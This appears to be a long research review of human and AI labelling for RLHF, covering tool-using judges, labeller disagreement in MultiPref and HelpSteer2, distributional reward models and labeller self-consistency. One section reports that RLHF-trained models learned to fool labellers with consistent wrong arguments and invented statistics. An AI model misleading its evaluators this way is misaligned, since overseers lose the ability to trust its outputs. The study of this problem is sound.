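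The tools didn't always help. On 116 maths problems that GPT-4o had previously failed, the detailed prompt alone beat every version with tools, and the tool-using judges picked the right solution only about 56 percent of the time. On simple programming tasks, which judges already got right more than 97 percent of the time, tools lowered accuracy by up to nine points. They also lowered it by up to two points on general chat and safety comparisons. In some of these, the user had made a dangerous request, and the judge fact-checked both responses and chose the more accurate one instead of the refusal. Giving GPT-4o search and a code interpreter without the step-by-step procedure produced no notable gain on any of four datasets.

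Tools were most useful for competition-level programming, where Findeis and colleagues paired correct human solutions with incorrect ones from GPT-4. Without tools, every judge chose the wrong program more often than the right one, possibly because language models favour text that resembles their own. Running the code raised the accuracy of the judge with the detailed prompt from 38 to 72 percent.

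A fluent response can mislead an AI checker as well. Niwa and colleagues gave six models the passage needed to judge each claim and asked whether the passage supported it. One small open model, LLM-jp-4, marked 54 percent of the claims as supported, which was about the true share. When the researchers also showed it the question and the full response containing the claim, it marked 93 percent as supported, despite instructions to judge the claim alone. The other three small open models had the same weakness. Two stronger commercial models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, were much less affected.

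### Whether an assistant removes errors or passes on its own

An AI could help labellers instead of replacing them. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, tested this in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They took 1,918 sentences from responses by Google's Gemini models and asked labellers whether each was accurate. The correct answers came from other people whose work the researchers considered high quality.

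Individual labellers were right 75.1 percent of the time, and an AI fact-checker with web search was right 87.7 percent. But the AI did much worse on 280 sentences where its confidence was low, scoring 60.5 percent compared with 71.3 percent for the majority vote of unassisted labellers. Accuracy on the whole set rose to 89.3 percent when the researchers used the AI's verdict where it was confident and the labellers' majority vote where it wasn't. That figure is probably a little high, because they chose the confidence cutoff on the same sentences they used for testing.

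They then tried nine ways of showing labellers the AI's work on the low-confidence sentences. Only one clearly helped. Labellers who saw the search results and quoted passages, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, were right 73.3 percent of the time, compared with 69.3 percent for those without help.

The effects of the other displays depended on whether the AI was right. When the AI was right, showing its reasoning and verdict raised labellers' accuracy from 71.3 percent to about 85 percent. When it was wrong, the same display lowered their accuracy significantly below the 61.5 percent they achieved alone. These gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Showing only search results and quotations raised accuracy less when the AI was right, to 79.3 percent, but did not lower it when the AI was wrong.

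An AI assistant can remove some errors and pass its own errors on to labellers at the same time, and a developer who looks only at average accuracy won't see either effect. The researchers had warned labellers repeatedly that the AI might be mistaken. Showing them two AI arguments, one for each verdict, made them less likely to follow a wrong verdict but no more accurate. They may have ignored the extra text.

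The benefit of showing evidence also disappeared with practice. When the researchers returned to the same pool of labellers later, accuracy without assistance on the full set had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 percent. Search results and quotations no longer made a significant difference, and the display with the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence now lowered accuracy overall. The 7.6-point rise in unassisted accuracy is larger than the gain from any display on the hard sentences, though some of it could come from weaker labellers dropping out.

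Another precaution is to have labellers record their own judgement before they see a model's. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels what a text reveals about its writer, did this, and the model did find things people had overlooked. In earlier routine labelling, more than 90 percent of the labels were right for eight of nine traits, but for many traits labellers had found only about half of the cases. These figures come from texts on which people and the model had disagreed, so labellers probably miss a smaller share of cases in general.

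### Training a model on judgements it can fool

All these tests measure how well people judge a fixed set of responses. In RLHF, the responses change because training rewards whatever labellers approve of. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measures how this affects the labellers' accuracy.

In the first task, a model answered a question about a long passage by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which option was correct. They could consult the passage and received extra pay for a right answer. In the second task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own tests.

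The researchers compared each model before and after RLHF. For the reading questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and one trained on general chatbot preferences. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. Labellers in a pilot had written only two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers imitated them by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

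| Task and source of the reward | Wrong judgements, before → after RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models barely became more correct, but people approved of their outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often. In the first row, people ended up wrong 58.5 percent of the time about a question with two possible answers, which is worse than the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

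The labellers tried at least as hard after RLHF as before. They still used the full three minutes on the reading task, and on programming they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests. But the outputs had become harder to fault. Before RLHF, a wrong argument often contradicted itself, sometimes defending one option and ending with the other. Afterwards, wrong arguments were more consistent and their made-up evidence was more convincing. In one case, the model invented statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and a labeller cited them as the reason for agreeing. Wrong programs became harder to read and passed every test the labellers wrote.

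The time limit matters a great deal here because the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (some 3,700 words), which take about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace. In three minutes, people could only search for relevant lines and otherwise had to rely on the argument. They might have done much better with an hour each. But a labeller comparing two long responses at normal rates of pay has similarly little time, and Anthropic's labellers rewarded dead links that they could have tested with a click.

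The models were also small, with about seven billion parameters, and people judged one output at a time instead of comparing two. Another experiment by Wen and colleagues supports the explanation that flawed rewards were the cause. Models trained on actual correctness gave more correct answers, and people mistook their wrong answers for correct ones far less often.

### When labellers agree on the wrong response

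Random mistakes in preference labels largely cancel out. But if a false statement sounds right, most labellers will miss it for the same reason, and their labels will all be biased towards the response that contains it.

Suppose one response contains a serious error but reads slightly better, and 90 percent of labellers miss the error and choose that response. Two labellers then agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 percent of the time. On balanced pairs this is a kappa of 0.64, which is acceptable by the usual guideline. A majority of three labellers picks the flawed response 97 percent of the time, so collecting more labels per pair makes the result worse.

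Suppose that a fifth of the pairs in a dataset are like this, and that on the rest, 90 percent of labellers choose the better response. Two labellers picked at random will then agree 82 percent of the time on every pair. A reward model that learns the majority choice will score 90 percent accuracy on held-out labels while preferring the false response in a fifth of all pairs. The labels would not reveal these errors, because a dataset without them could have the same agreement and accuracy. The agreement ceiling would not reveal them either, because labellers may be predictably wrong.

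If five labellers are each right 75.1 percent of the time and make mistakes independently, their majority should be right about 90 percent of the time. Jain and colleagues collected between five and six judgements per sentence on average, but the majority was right only 80.6 percent of the time. This suggests that the labellers tended to make mistakes on the same sentences.

In the programming task, two people's verdicts on the same program correlated at 0.63, but a person's verdict correlated with the program's actual correctness at only 0.49. The crude reward for passing two easy tests predicted people's verdicts better than correctness did, with a correlation of 0.59. Reward-model accuracy is usually measured by agreement with labellers, so a reward that checks only what labellers check can score higher than one that is always right.

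The way a project combines its labels can affect how many of these errors it misses. *JuICE* (2026), a collection of cultural and linguistic errors in model responses, uses two language models to propose errors that people may have missed. A proposed error enters the collection only if both human labellers confirm it. This keeps out false alarms but also discards any real error that only one labeller can recognise.

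Niwa and colleagues instead count a claim as refuted if two labellers say there isn't enough information but the third finds a page that refutes it. Ordinary preference labels don't allow for giving evidence more weight than uncertainty, because they record only which response each person chose. When two labellers pick the fluent response and a third picks the other after looking up a date, the majority label is wrong, and the label from the only person who checked looks like noise.

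## MultiPref and HelpSteer2: disagreement that is not a mistake

A labeller who disagrees with everyone else may be the only one who looked up a date, or may have wanted a different kind of answer. To study such disagreement, researchers need several labels for the same pair of responses. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined two collections with such labels in *Diverging Preferences* and concluded that most of the disagreement came from unclear requests and differences in taste, not from labellers' mistakes.

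MultiPref, from the Allen Institute for AI, contains about 10,000 pairs. Four people judged each pair and could call a tie or say that one response was slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2, from NVIDIA, contains about 12,000 pairs. Three to five people rated the helpfulness of both responses from 1 to 5, and Zhang and colleagues subtracted one rating from the other to get each person's preference. They counted a difference of one point as slight and anything larger as significant.

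### How often labellers diverge

By the paper's definition, a pair has "diverging preferences" if its labellers disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. About 39 percent of the pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent of those in HelpSteer2 meet this definition.

On their own, these shares don't show that people want different things. The more labellers a pair has, the more likely it is that at least one will dissent. If four people each slip at random on 12 percent of pairs, about 40 percent of pairs will have at least one dissenter. Strong preferences in opposite directions are better evidence of real disagreement. On 11 percent of pairs in MultiPref and 15 percent in HelpSteer2, some labellers significantly preferred one response while others significantly preferred the other. Strong preferences are also easier to reproduce. *Uncertainty-Normalized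 Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) held out one labeller's choice on pairs from HelpSteer3, a later NVIDIA collection, and looked at pairs where the other labellers all agreed about the winner. The stronger their stated preferences, the more often the held-out labeller agreed with them.

Zhang and colleagues also report a weighted kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. This measure weights each disagreement by the square of its distance on the scale, so "significantly better" against "slightly better" for the same response has a weight of 1, and strong preferences in opposite directions have a weight of 16. Kappa is one minus the ratio of the observed weighted disagreement to the weighted disagreement expected by chance.

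*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports a much higher weighted kappa of 0.878 for HelpSteer2-Preference, a related set of 9,125 pairs. Filtering probably explains much of the difference, because NVIDIA's original HelpSteer2 release left out samples with high disagreement and Zhang and colleagues put them back.

Another analysis of MultiPref suggests that random slips don't fully explain the disagreement. Two crowdworkers and two experts who had passed a screening labelled each pair. *Whose Gold?* (2026) kept only the pairs on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts agreed with each other, and found that the groups still disagreed substantially. If each labeller slipped independently on 12 percent of pairs, the groups would contradict each other on fewer than 4 percent of the pairs kept. Both groups still ranked the six models in MultiPref in the same order, because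 many disagreements cancel out in an average. The paper estimates that with ten models, the same amount of disagreement would have an 86 percent chance of changing the order.

### Ten reasons for a split

Zhang and colleagues read 100 pairs from each collection on which annotators disagreed and listed ten causes of disagreement. Three of the researchers then classified 50 more pairs from each collection.

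| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one response describes the server and the other shows its command prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | A question about necklaces gets 356 words or 53 | 38% | 44% |
| Format | A comparison of two regional hot pots uses a numbered list or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two bean recipes imitate the nonsense poem "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
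| Complexity | One account of Schrödinger's cat brings in the Copenhagen interpretation, the other speaks of absurd consequences | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Asked about physically disciplining a pet, one response objects and the other lists methods | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Given the garbled sum "Three x 9 minus s3v3n", one response gives up and the other tries | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | One response refuses to help design a game about overthrowing the US government, the other is keen | 5% | 4% |
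| Two kinds of refusal | Two responses reject a loaded question about Latinos in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | Asked how to find a generator of a mathematical group, a response names a method for finding primes | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to 161 and 162 percent because a pair can have several causes of disagreement. For example, a disputed refusal can count once for its reason and again for its form. The zeros for HelpSteer2 are probably due to its prompts. MultiPref, by contrast, includes requests from Anthropic's harmlessness data, which people wrote to provoke bad behaviour.

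The percentages are rough. Even if Zhang and colleagues counted all 150 pairs from each collection, a figure of 38 percent would have a standard error of four percentage points. The three people who classified the disagreements had a kappa of only 0.59 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, though a match counted only when two of them listed exactly the same causes.

A bigger problem is that they inferred the causes from reading the pairs instead of asking the labellers why they had disagreed. Two responses nearly always differ in length and format, so a reader looking for a reason will often find one there. They could have checked for this by also classifying some pairs on which everyone agreed. If verbosity had seemed just as relevant in those, it could hardly explain the disagreement. The list also has no category for a careless click. "Errors" means errors in a response, so this method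 could not have shown that labellers' own mistakes were common.

Zhang and colleagues would also have counted a disagreement as a difference in taste if they overlooked the factual error that caused it. This is most likely with long responses, which make more claims. If one labeller rejects a long answer because its fourth paragraph is wrong, and the researchers miss the error, they would attribute the disagreement to length. Since labellers often miss errors in fluent text, the 14 and 24 percent attributed to errors are probably too low.

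Still, when the three labellers in the audit by Yeh and colleagues disagreed, their own explanations suggest that plain mistakes were rarely the reason.

### Gold or silver

The necklace question was whether gold or silver makes a better gift. The 356-word response lists factors to consider, starting with style, while the 53-word one says it ultimately depends on personal preference.

Someone who has never bought jewellery may want the list, while someone standing in a shop may not want to spend a minute and a half reading a reply to a question with two options. Labellers can't tell from the prompt who is asking, so each has to imagine a user, and careful labellers can imagine different ones. Giving them more time or better reference works would not make them agree.

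Suppose 60 percent of labellers prefer a long response to a short one. A Bradley–Terry reward model that has learned this exactly will score the long response only slightly higher, which describes the split correctly. But a developer who uses the scores to pick the best of several outputs will pick the long one every time, and the 40 percent who prefer a short answer will never get one.

Researchers already knew that labellers favour longer responses on average. Zhang and colleagues add that individuals often disagree about length, which an average conceals.

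### Reward models on split pairs

If labellers split evenly between two responses, a reward model should give both about the same score. To see whether this happens, Zhang and colleagues trained reward models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each collection.

One of these models, trained on combined labels, predicted the helpfulness rating of each HelpSteer2 response. It favoured one response almost as firmly when labellers were split as when they agreed. When labellers agreed on a winner, the two predicted ratings differed by 1.57 points on average. The gap was 1.22 on pairs with diverging preferences, and 1.34 where labellers had strong preferences in both directions.

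Part of the reason is that a majority label doesn't record the size of the majority, so 3–1 and 4–0 votes look the same in training. But training on every individual label didn't solve the problem. In theory, a Bradley–Terry model trained that way should learn how large each split is, but it first has to learn which kinds of pairs divide people, and 10,000 pairs may be too few for that.

Larger models had similar trouble with ties. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a public reward model with 27 billion parameters, gave the higher-scoring response an average winning probability of 84 percent on MultiPref pairs where labellers agreed on a winner. On pairs that most labellers called a tie, the average was still 76 percent.

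Even with a perfectly trained model of this kind, a developer who sees two equal scores can't tell whether people are indifferent or sharply divided. The scores should be equal if everyone finds the two responses equally good, and also if half the labellers love the first response and half love the second.

### Predicting a spread of rewards

To separate these cases, Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model to predict two numbers for each response: an average reward μ, and a standard deviation σ that describes how much people's opinions vary. The rewards follow a normal distribution, and so does the difference between them:

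r(A) − r(B) ~ Normal(μ_A − μ_B, σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B).

The correlation ρ is there because someone who likes one of two similar responses will usually like the other. During training, the researchers set ρ according to the share of labellers who called the pair a tie.

A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. Training then brings the predicted probability of each answer close to the share of labellers who gave it.

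If two responses have the same average score and, for simplicity, no correlation, the model's prediction depends on their standard deviations. When both are 0.2, it predicts that 92 percent of people will call a tie. When both are 1.5, it predicts that only 19 percent will, while 24 percent will significantly prefer the first response and 24 percent the second. An ordinary reward model would give a score gap of zero in both cases.

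The researchers used AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well each model could find the strongly split pairs. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen strongly split pair gets a higher "split" score than a randomly chosen one that is not strongly split. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect sorting gives 1.

| Reward model | Accuracy, MultiPref | AUROC, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | AUROC, HelpSteer2 |
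|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Average and spread | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Probability of each rating, 1 to 5 | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The paper's main gain, 0.16, is the difference between the best distributional model and a standard one on each collection. On MultiPref, the distributional model ranks the split pair higher about 62 times in 100, compared with 46 for the Bradley–Terry model. This is a real improvement, but the distributional model still gets the order wrong almost four times in ten.

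Accuracy hardly changes, because knowing the size of a majority doesn't change which response is the better guess. A developer can use the spread of preferences to identify pairs to treat with caution, but it doesn't raise the maximum agreement a model can reach with annotators.

A normal distribution has only one peak, so it poorly describes the ratings of a response that some people rate 1 and others rate 5. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) allows several peaks, and finds them more often on HelpSteer2 responses with stronger disagreement. By contrast, *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) discards the most divided pairs. It converts votes into shares, counting a tie as half a vote for each side, and drops every pair split exactly 50–50.

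Zhang and colleagues found that language models acting as judges also pick a winner about as often when people disagree as when they agree. On MultiPref, an AI judge picked one in 73.1 percent of the pairs with an agreed winner and 73.8 percent of the split ones. Judging this way can penalise a chatbot for asking what the user meant. The researchers used their rating-based model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a test of real user requests. For 21 of them, some responses complied and others refused, and WildBench's AI judge preferred compliance every time. For six others, a chatbot asked for clarification, and it lost on five of them.

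### Better instructions

Some disagreement disappears when labellers get clearer instructions. For the image benchmark *Multimodal RewardBench*, Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) asked groups of three experts whether each response was correct and which of two was better. In pilot rounds, some labellers objected to points that nobody could settle, such as whether the liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. Others could have accepted a true but useless caption such as "this is a photo of a person".

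The researchers rewrote the instructions to focus on major errors and major omissions. All three experts then agreed on 75% of correctness judgements, up from 61%, and the share of comparisons without disagreement rose from 63% to 75%.

We can convert the first figure into an agreement rate. When three people answer yes or no, either all three pairs agree or exactly one does. If all three people agree on a share u of the questions, the average agreement rate is therefore (1 + 2u)/3, which rose from 74 to 83 percent. By the formula in the first section, rewriting a page of guidelines raised the highest possible ceiling, an apparent limit of human judgement, from about 85 to 91 percent.

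The earlier disagreement was not necessarily all error, because the new instructions partly changed the question. They told labellers to ignore doubtful points that some had considered important. A developer could settle the necklace question in the same way, with a rule that the shorter answer is better whenever both are adequate. Labellers would agree more, but their labels would reflect the developer's taste instead of their own. Correctness is also easier to define than overall quality, so agreement may not rise as much for ordinary preference labels.

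### Rating one response or choosing between two

How the question is asked also affects which pairs people disagree about. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 graduate students judge 720 pairs of responses from Anthropic's dialogues. Two students judged each pair. Each of them rated the two responses individually from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, chose between them or called a tie.

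Agreement was almost the same in the two formats, with a kappa of 0.38 for preferences worked out from the ratings and 0.40 for direct choices. The study therefore does not support the common belief that comparing is easier than rating. But the students disagreed about mostly different pairs in each format. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if its two judgements were at least three points apart. The overlap between the ambiguous items in the two formats was only 0.25, where 1 means identical sets. They conclude that ambiguity depends more on the design of the task than on the responses.

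That conclusion goes too far. Two labels are a very noisy test of ambiguity, because two people will agree half the time even on a pair that divides the population evenly. The overlap would therefore be low even if the same pairs were contentious in both formats, and it is still about twice the 0.11 that unrelated sets of this size would produce. The students also did the two tasks at different times, so some may have changed their minds. Having a group answer in the same format twice would have shown how often that happened.

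Comparisons do produce more agreement in some tasks. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts judged aesthetic quality both by rating and by comparing, and their rankings were closer to the group's when they compared. When rating, one expert gave the lowest or highest score 10 percent of the time and another did so 81 percent of the time. Subtracting one rating from another, as Zhang and colleagues did for HelpSteer2, corrects for labellers who are generous overall but not for those who favour extreme scores. Some of the "significant" preferences in HelpSteer2 may come from this second group.

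### Twenty-five opinions on each response

Four or five labels per item can show that people disagree but give little information about how the population divides. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 labels per item. They used 50 open-ended requests, such as "Write a metaphor about time", and gathered 18,750 ratings of single responses and 12,500 comparisons. If people choose by coin flip, the majority share among 25 votes averages 58 percent, much closer to the true 50 percent than with five votes.

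Scores from 56 language models, six highly ranked reward models and four AI judges were a clearly worse match for average human ratings when responses divided people or were similar in quality. People often gave several responses about the same average rating, while reward models gave them quite different scores.

Some of this drop is a statistical effect and would occur even with a good reward model. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2, the average of 25 has a standard error of 0.24. Among responses whose true averages differ by only a few tenths of a point, much of the variation in the human averages is chance, which no model can predict. Testing how well the average rating from 12 of the people predicts the average from the other 13 on the same responses would measure this effect. If the models did worse than that, the difference would be due to the models themselves.

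### Who counts as unreliable

Several recent methods estimate how reliable each labeller is. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) assume that each pair of responses has a hidden true preference: the first response, the second or a tie. Their method estimates the true preferences from the votes, then estimates how often each labeller gives one answer when another is true. It then re-estimates the true preferences, giving more weight to labellers with lower error rates, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

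Under a simple vote, 12 percent of pairs in each dataset were ties. This method raised the share to 29 percent in MultiPref and 32 percent in HelpSteer2. Huang and colleagues dropped the ties and trained language models on the remaining pairs, giving most weight to those on which reliable labellers agreed. On Arena-Hard, a test of demanding requests with an AI judge, the win rate of a Llama 3 model trained on MultiPref rose from 43.7 to 46.6 percent, while that of a stronger model, Qwen2.5, fell slightly, from 78.2 to 77.1 percent. Simply removing the labels with the lowest stated confidence raised the Llama 3 model's win rate to 45.2 percent. *RE-PO* (2025), which also estimates how reliable each MultiPref labeller is, reports gains of three to four points on AlpacaEval, a similar test that corrects for response length.

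The HelpSteer2 reliability estimates are hard to interpret because the data doesn't identify labellers. Huang and colleagues instead treated each position in the list of labels as one person, which gave them six "labellers" with reliabilities from 0.479 to 0.699. According to Zhang and colleagues, about 1,000 people labelled HelpSteer2, so each of the six reliabilities must be an average over many people.

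More fundamentally, such methods can treat labellers with a minority taste as unreliable. Suppose length decides half of all pairs, with four fifths of labellers preferring the longer response, and everyone agrees on the other half. A labeller who always prefers the shorter response when length decides will match the inferred true preference on half of all pairs, the same as someone who clicks at random. The method will then give this person almost no weight, even on pairs where only they noticed a mistake in one of the responses.

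Huang and colleagues say their hidden preference is a statistical summary, not a claim that one answer is objectively correct. Their method also sets many contested pairs aside instead of picking a winner. But people with unusual tastes still lose influence over the remaining pairs, and a test with an AI judge can't show whether the resulting model serves them worse.

Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) make a related objection in *Hidden Consensus* to any method that keeps only one winning response. They asked 20 Malaysians which of three responses to a question were acceptable, with three people judging each of 107 questions. For example, one person may say Malaysia became independent in 1957, when Malaya left British rule, and another may say 1963, when Malaysia was formed. On 79 percent of the questions, a majority accepted more than one response, so choosing a single winner would discard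 an answer that most people found acceptable.

The 79 percent is weaker evidence of cultural differences than it seems. Participants accepted 65 percent of all responses. If they had accepted each response independently at random at that rate, about 80 percent of questions would have had two or more majority-approved responses. The result mainly shows that people find most responses acceptable when they don't have to choose between them. That still matters for preference labels, because a "rejected" response is often only slightly worse than the one chosen.

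An alternative is to predict each labeller's own choices. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of ways to model disagreement, describes systems that learn a separate profile for every labeller without assuming a hidden true answer. Such a system can learn that someone prefers short answers instead of treating that person as unreliable. It needs to know who gave each label, which many datasets don't record. NVIDIA at first published only average scores for HelpSteer2, and *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) urges developers to release individual labels routinely.

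They also need people whose preferences are stable over time. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* gives the example of someone who rates the same correct explanation 89 on one occasion and 15 on another. In such a case, there may be no stable preference to learn. Neither MultiPref nor HelpSteer2 can rule this out. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that distinguishing an ambiguous item from a labeller's lasting tendency or a change of circumstances takes repeated judgements.

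## Whether the same person gives the same label twice

Researchers can tell lasting preferences from changes of mind by asking the same person to judge the same responses more than once, but few projects do this. Shvets (2026) points out in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* that most work on disagreement compares different people at one point in time.

### Ten people, three days later

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a rare repeat test with recent chatbots. Its main subject is whether people like answers that draw on an assistant's memory of them. Participants built a profile from their own ChatGPT history, then compared pairs of responses to questions they had asked before. The same model wrote both responses, one with entries from the person's profile and one without. For each person, the researchers chose the 15 pairs in which the profile most changed the substance of the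 response.

In one pair, the user had a presentation due the next afternoon and asked when to work on it. Both responses gave a detailed schedule. The one with memory put the main session at noon, because the profile listed noon as the user's most productive time. The user rated the other response "much better".

The five-point scale offered "much better" and "slightly better" for either response, with "about the same" in the middle. Ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. The 95 percent margins in the table were calculated by treating every judgement as independent.

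| First answer | Preferred the same response again | Self-agreement | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | ±13 points |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | ±18 points |
| All pairs | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | ±11 points |

The true margins are wider, because some people are more consistent than others and each person contributed seven or eight pairs on average. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between one person's results, the overall margin grows to about ±14 points. The 15-point gap between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance, and self-agreement on slight preferences can't be distinguished from coin flips.

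The self-agreement rate also depends on how the researchers counted ties. The first two rows account for all 75 pairs, so nobody repeated a pair they had first called "about the same", although 18 percent of the judgements in the main data were ties. A switch from a preference to "about the same" counted as a change, but the paper doesn't report how many of the 24 changes were of this kind. If 18 percent of the second answers were ties, participants reversed their preference on only about 11 pairs. Breaking those ties by coin flip would put self-agreement at about 77 percent.

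The choice of pairs probably raised the figure a little. Strong preferences made up 61 percent of the repeated pairs but about 43 percent of the preferences in the main data. Reweighting the two rates to match the main data's mix gives 65 percent.

Some people may also have had a good reason to change their answer. Three days later, the presentation was over, so a user who no longer needed a schedule might have judged the two responses by a different standard.

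### A ceiling for personal reward models

If a person sometimes gives different labels to the same comparison, there is a limit to how accurately even a reward model built for that person can predict their choices. A model that knew the labeller could in principle predict every choice if people were perfectly consistent and differed only in taste.

The ceiling formula from the first section still works if p stands for the share of occasions on which one person would choose response A. Self-agreement of 68 percent then puts the personal ceiling between 68 percent and (1 + √0.36)/2 = 80 percent. The sampling margin of ±11 points on self-agreement could alone put the upper end anywhere from 69 to 88 percent.

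*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports that its reward model was 72.8 percent accurate on strong preferences, and describes this as approaching the 73.9 percent rate at which people repeated those preferences. But the self-agreement rate is only the lowest possible ceiling on a model's accuracy. With 73.9 percent self-agreement, the ceiling could be as high as 85 percent, so the model may still have a lot of room to improve.

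The formula also assumes that a person's two judgements are independent. Someone who remembers the first answer may repeat it to be consistent, which makes preferences look more stable than they are. Suppose participants remembered and copied their first answer on 20 percent of pairs. An overall rate of 68 percent would then mean they agreed with themselves on only 60 percent of the rest, since 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68. The highest possible ceiling would drop from 80 to 72 percent. Three days is long enough to forget most choices between two schedules, but participants were judging answers to their own questions, which are easier to remember than a stranger's.

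### Separating taste from instability

Self-agreement is most useful next to the agreement rate between people on the same pairs. For one pair, let dᵢ = 2pᵢ − 1, where pᵢ is how often person i would choose response A. Then

self-agreement = (1 + average of dᵢ²)/2,

agreement between people = (1 + (average of dᵢ)²)/2.

The difference between the two rates is half the variance of dᵢ across people, which measures how much people's lasting preferences differ. If the rates are equal, everyone has the same tendencies and all the disagreement comes from people changing their own answers. If self-agreement is 100 percent, all the disagreement comes from lasting differences in taste.

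The memory study can't provide both rates because each participant judged different pairs, but an older study of translations can. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) asked 14 university students to compare 400 pairs of machine translations from German to English. The students could also answer "no preference". They saw 100 of the pairs twice, in different sections of the task.

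Agreement corrected for chance averaged 0.51 between a student's two answers and 0.24 between students. (The measure, Krippendorff's alpha, can be read much like kappa.) For balanced two-way choices, these figures divide the variation in the labels into three parts:

| Source of variation | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences that the students shared | 0.24 | 24% |
| Stable differences between students | 0.51 − 0.24 | 27% |
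| Changes in one student's answers | 1 − 0.51 | 49% |

The "no preference" option makes this split approximate, and labellers who remembered their earlier answers may have seemed more consistent than they were. Still, if the split is roughly right, labellers' changes of mind caused more variation than differences in their tastes. Knowing everything about a labeller's lasting preferences would raise a reward model's maximum accuracy from about 74 to 86 percent.

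The students varied a great deal in how consistently they labelled. When Kreutzer and colleagues kept only the five who agreed with themselves most often, agreement between students rose from 0.24 to 0.39. Those five had an average self-agreement of 0.73, so even students who labelled consistently disagreed with each other.

These were single sentences, and longer responses could give people more reasons to change their minds. Clear criteria seem to make people more consistent. In *Soft Measures for Extracting Causal Collective Intelligence* (2024), people compared lists of causal relations extracted from a text and repeated their judgements 90.5 percent of the time. They followed written rules, such as preferring names close to the wording of the text. Such rules leave people less to decide than the question of which response a user would prefer.

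### Preferences formed during the task

People may give unstable answers because they often have no preference until someone asks for one. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) use decades of survey research to argue that this happens in AI labelling too. Political scientists found in the 1960s that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same policy question months apart. Psychologists later found that people can choose one option over another and still give the rejected one a higher rating.

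According to the paper, people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. On unfamiliar or value-laden questions, though, a person may build a judgement from whatever stands out at the time. For example, a neutral answer about whether a celebrity is a good role model can seem balanced to someone on one occasion and evasive on another. The paper treats a label made this way as weak evidence of what the person values, and a label given without any preference as no evidence.

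Ghafouri and colleagues reanalysed two datasets, neither of which uses comparisons. In one of them, PRISM, people scored individual chatbot responses. The researchers found 44 cases in which someone gave identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person gave 10, 50 and 100 to the same reply to "Hello". The researchers judged that 25 of the 44 cases showed no real preference and 14 showed a preference constructed on the spot.

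Those counts don't show how common instability is, because the researchers selected only cases where the score had changed. They also inferred the reason for each change from the content. They classed every changed score on a greeting as an absence of preference, reasoning that nobody could care much about a greeting.

In the other dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful a user's *request* is. Some requests had nearly the same meaning but different wording. Only 5 percent of people gave scores more than 30 points apart to two questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, compared with 24 percent for two requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. This fits the idea that people improvise more on unfamiliar questions, although some may have seen a real difference between "ignoring alarms" and suppressing an automatic shutdown.

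The paper reports that removing inconsistent labellers from PluriHarms changes the majority's verdict on 18.6 percent of requests and moves average scores by more than 13 points, but its details support smaller effects. The 13.19 points are the gap between the more consistent and less consistent halves of the labellers. Removing one half would move the overall average by about half as much, or 6.6 points.

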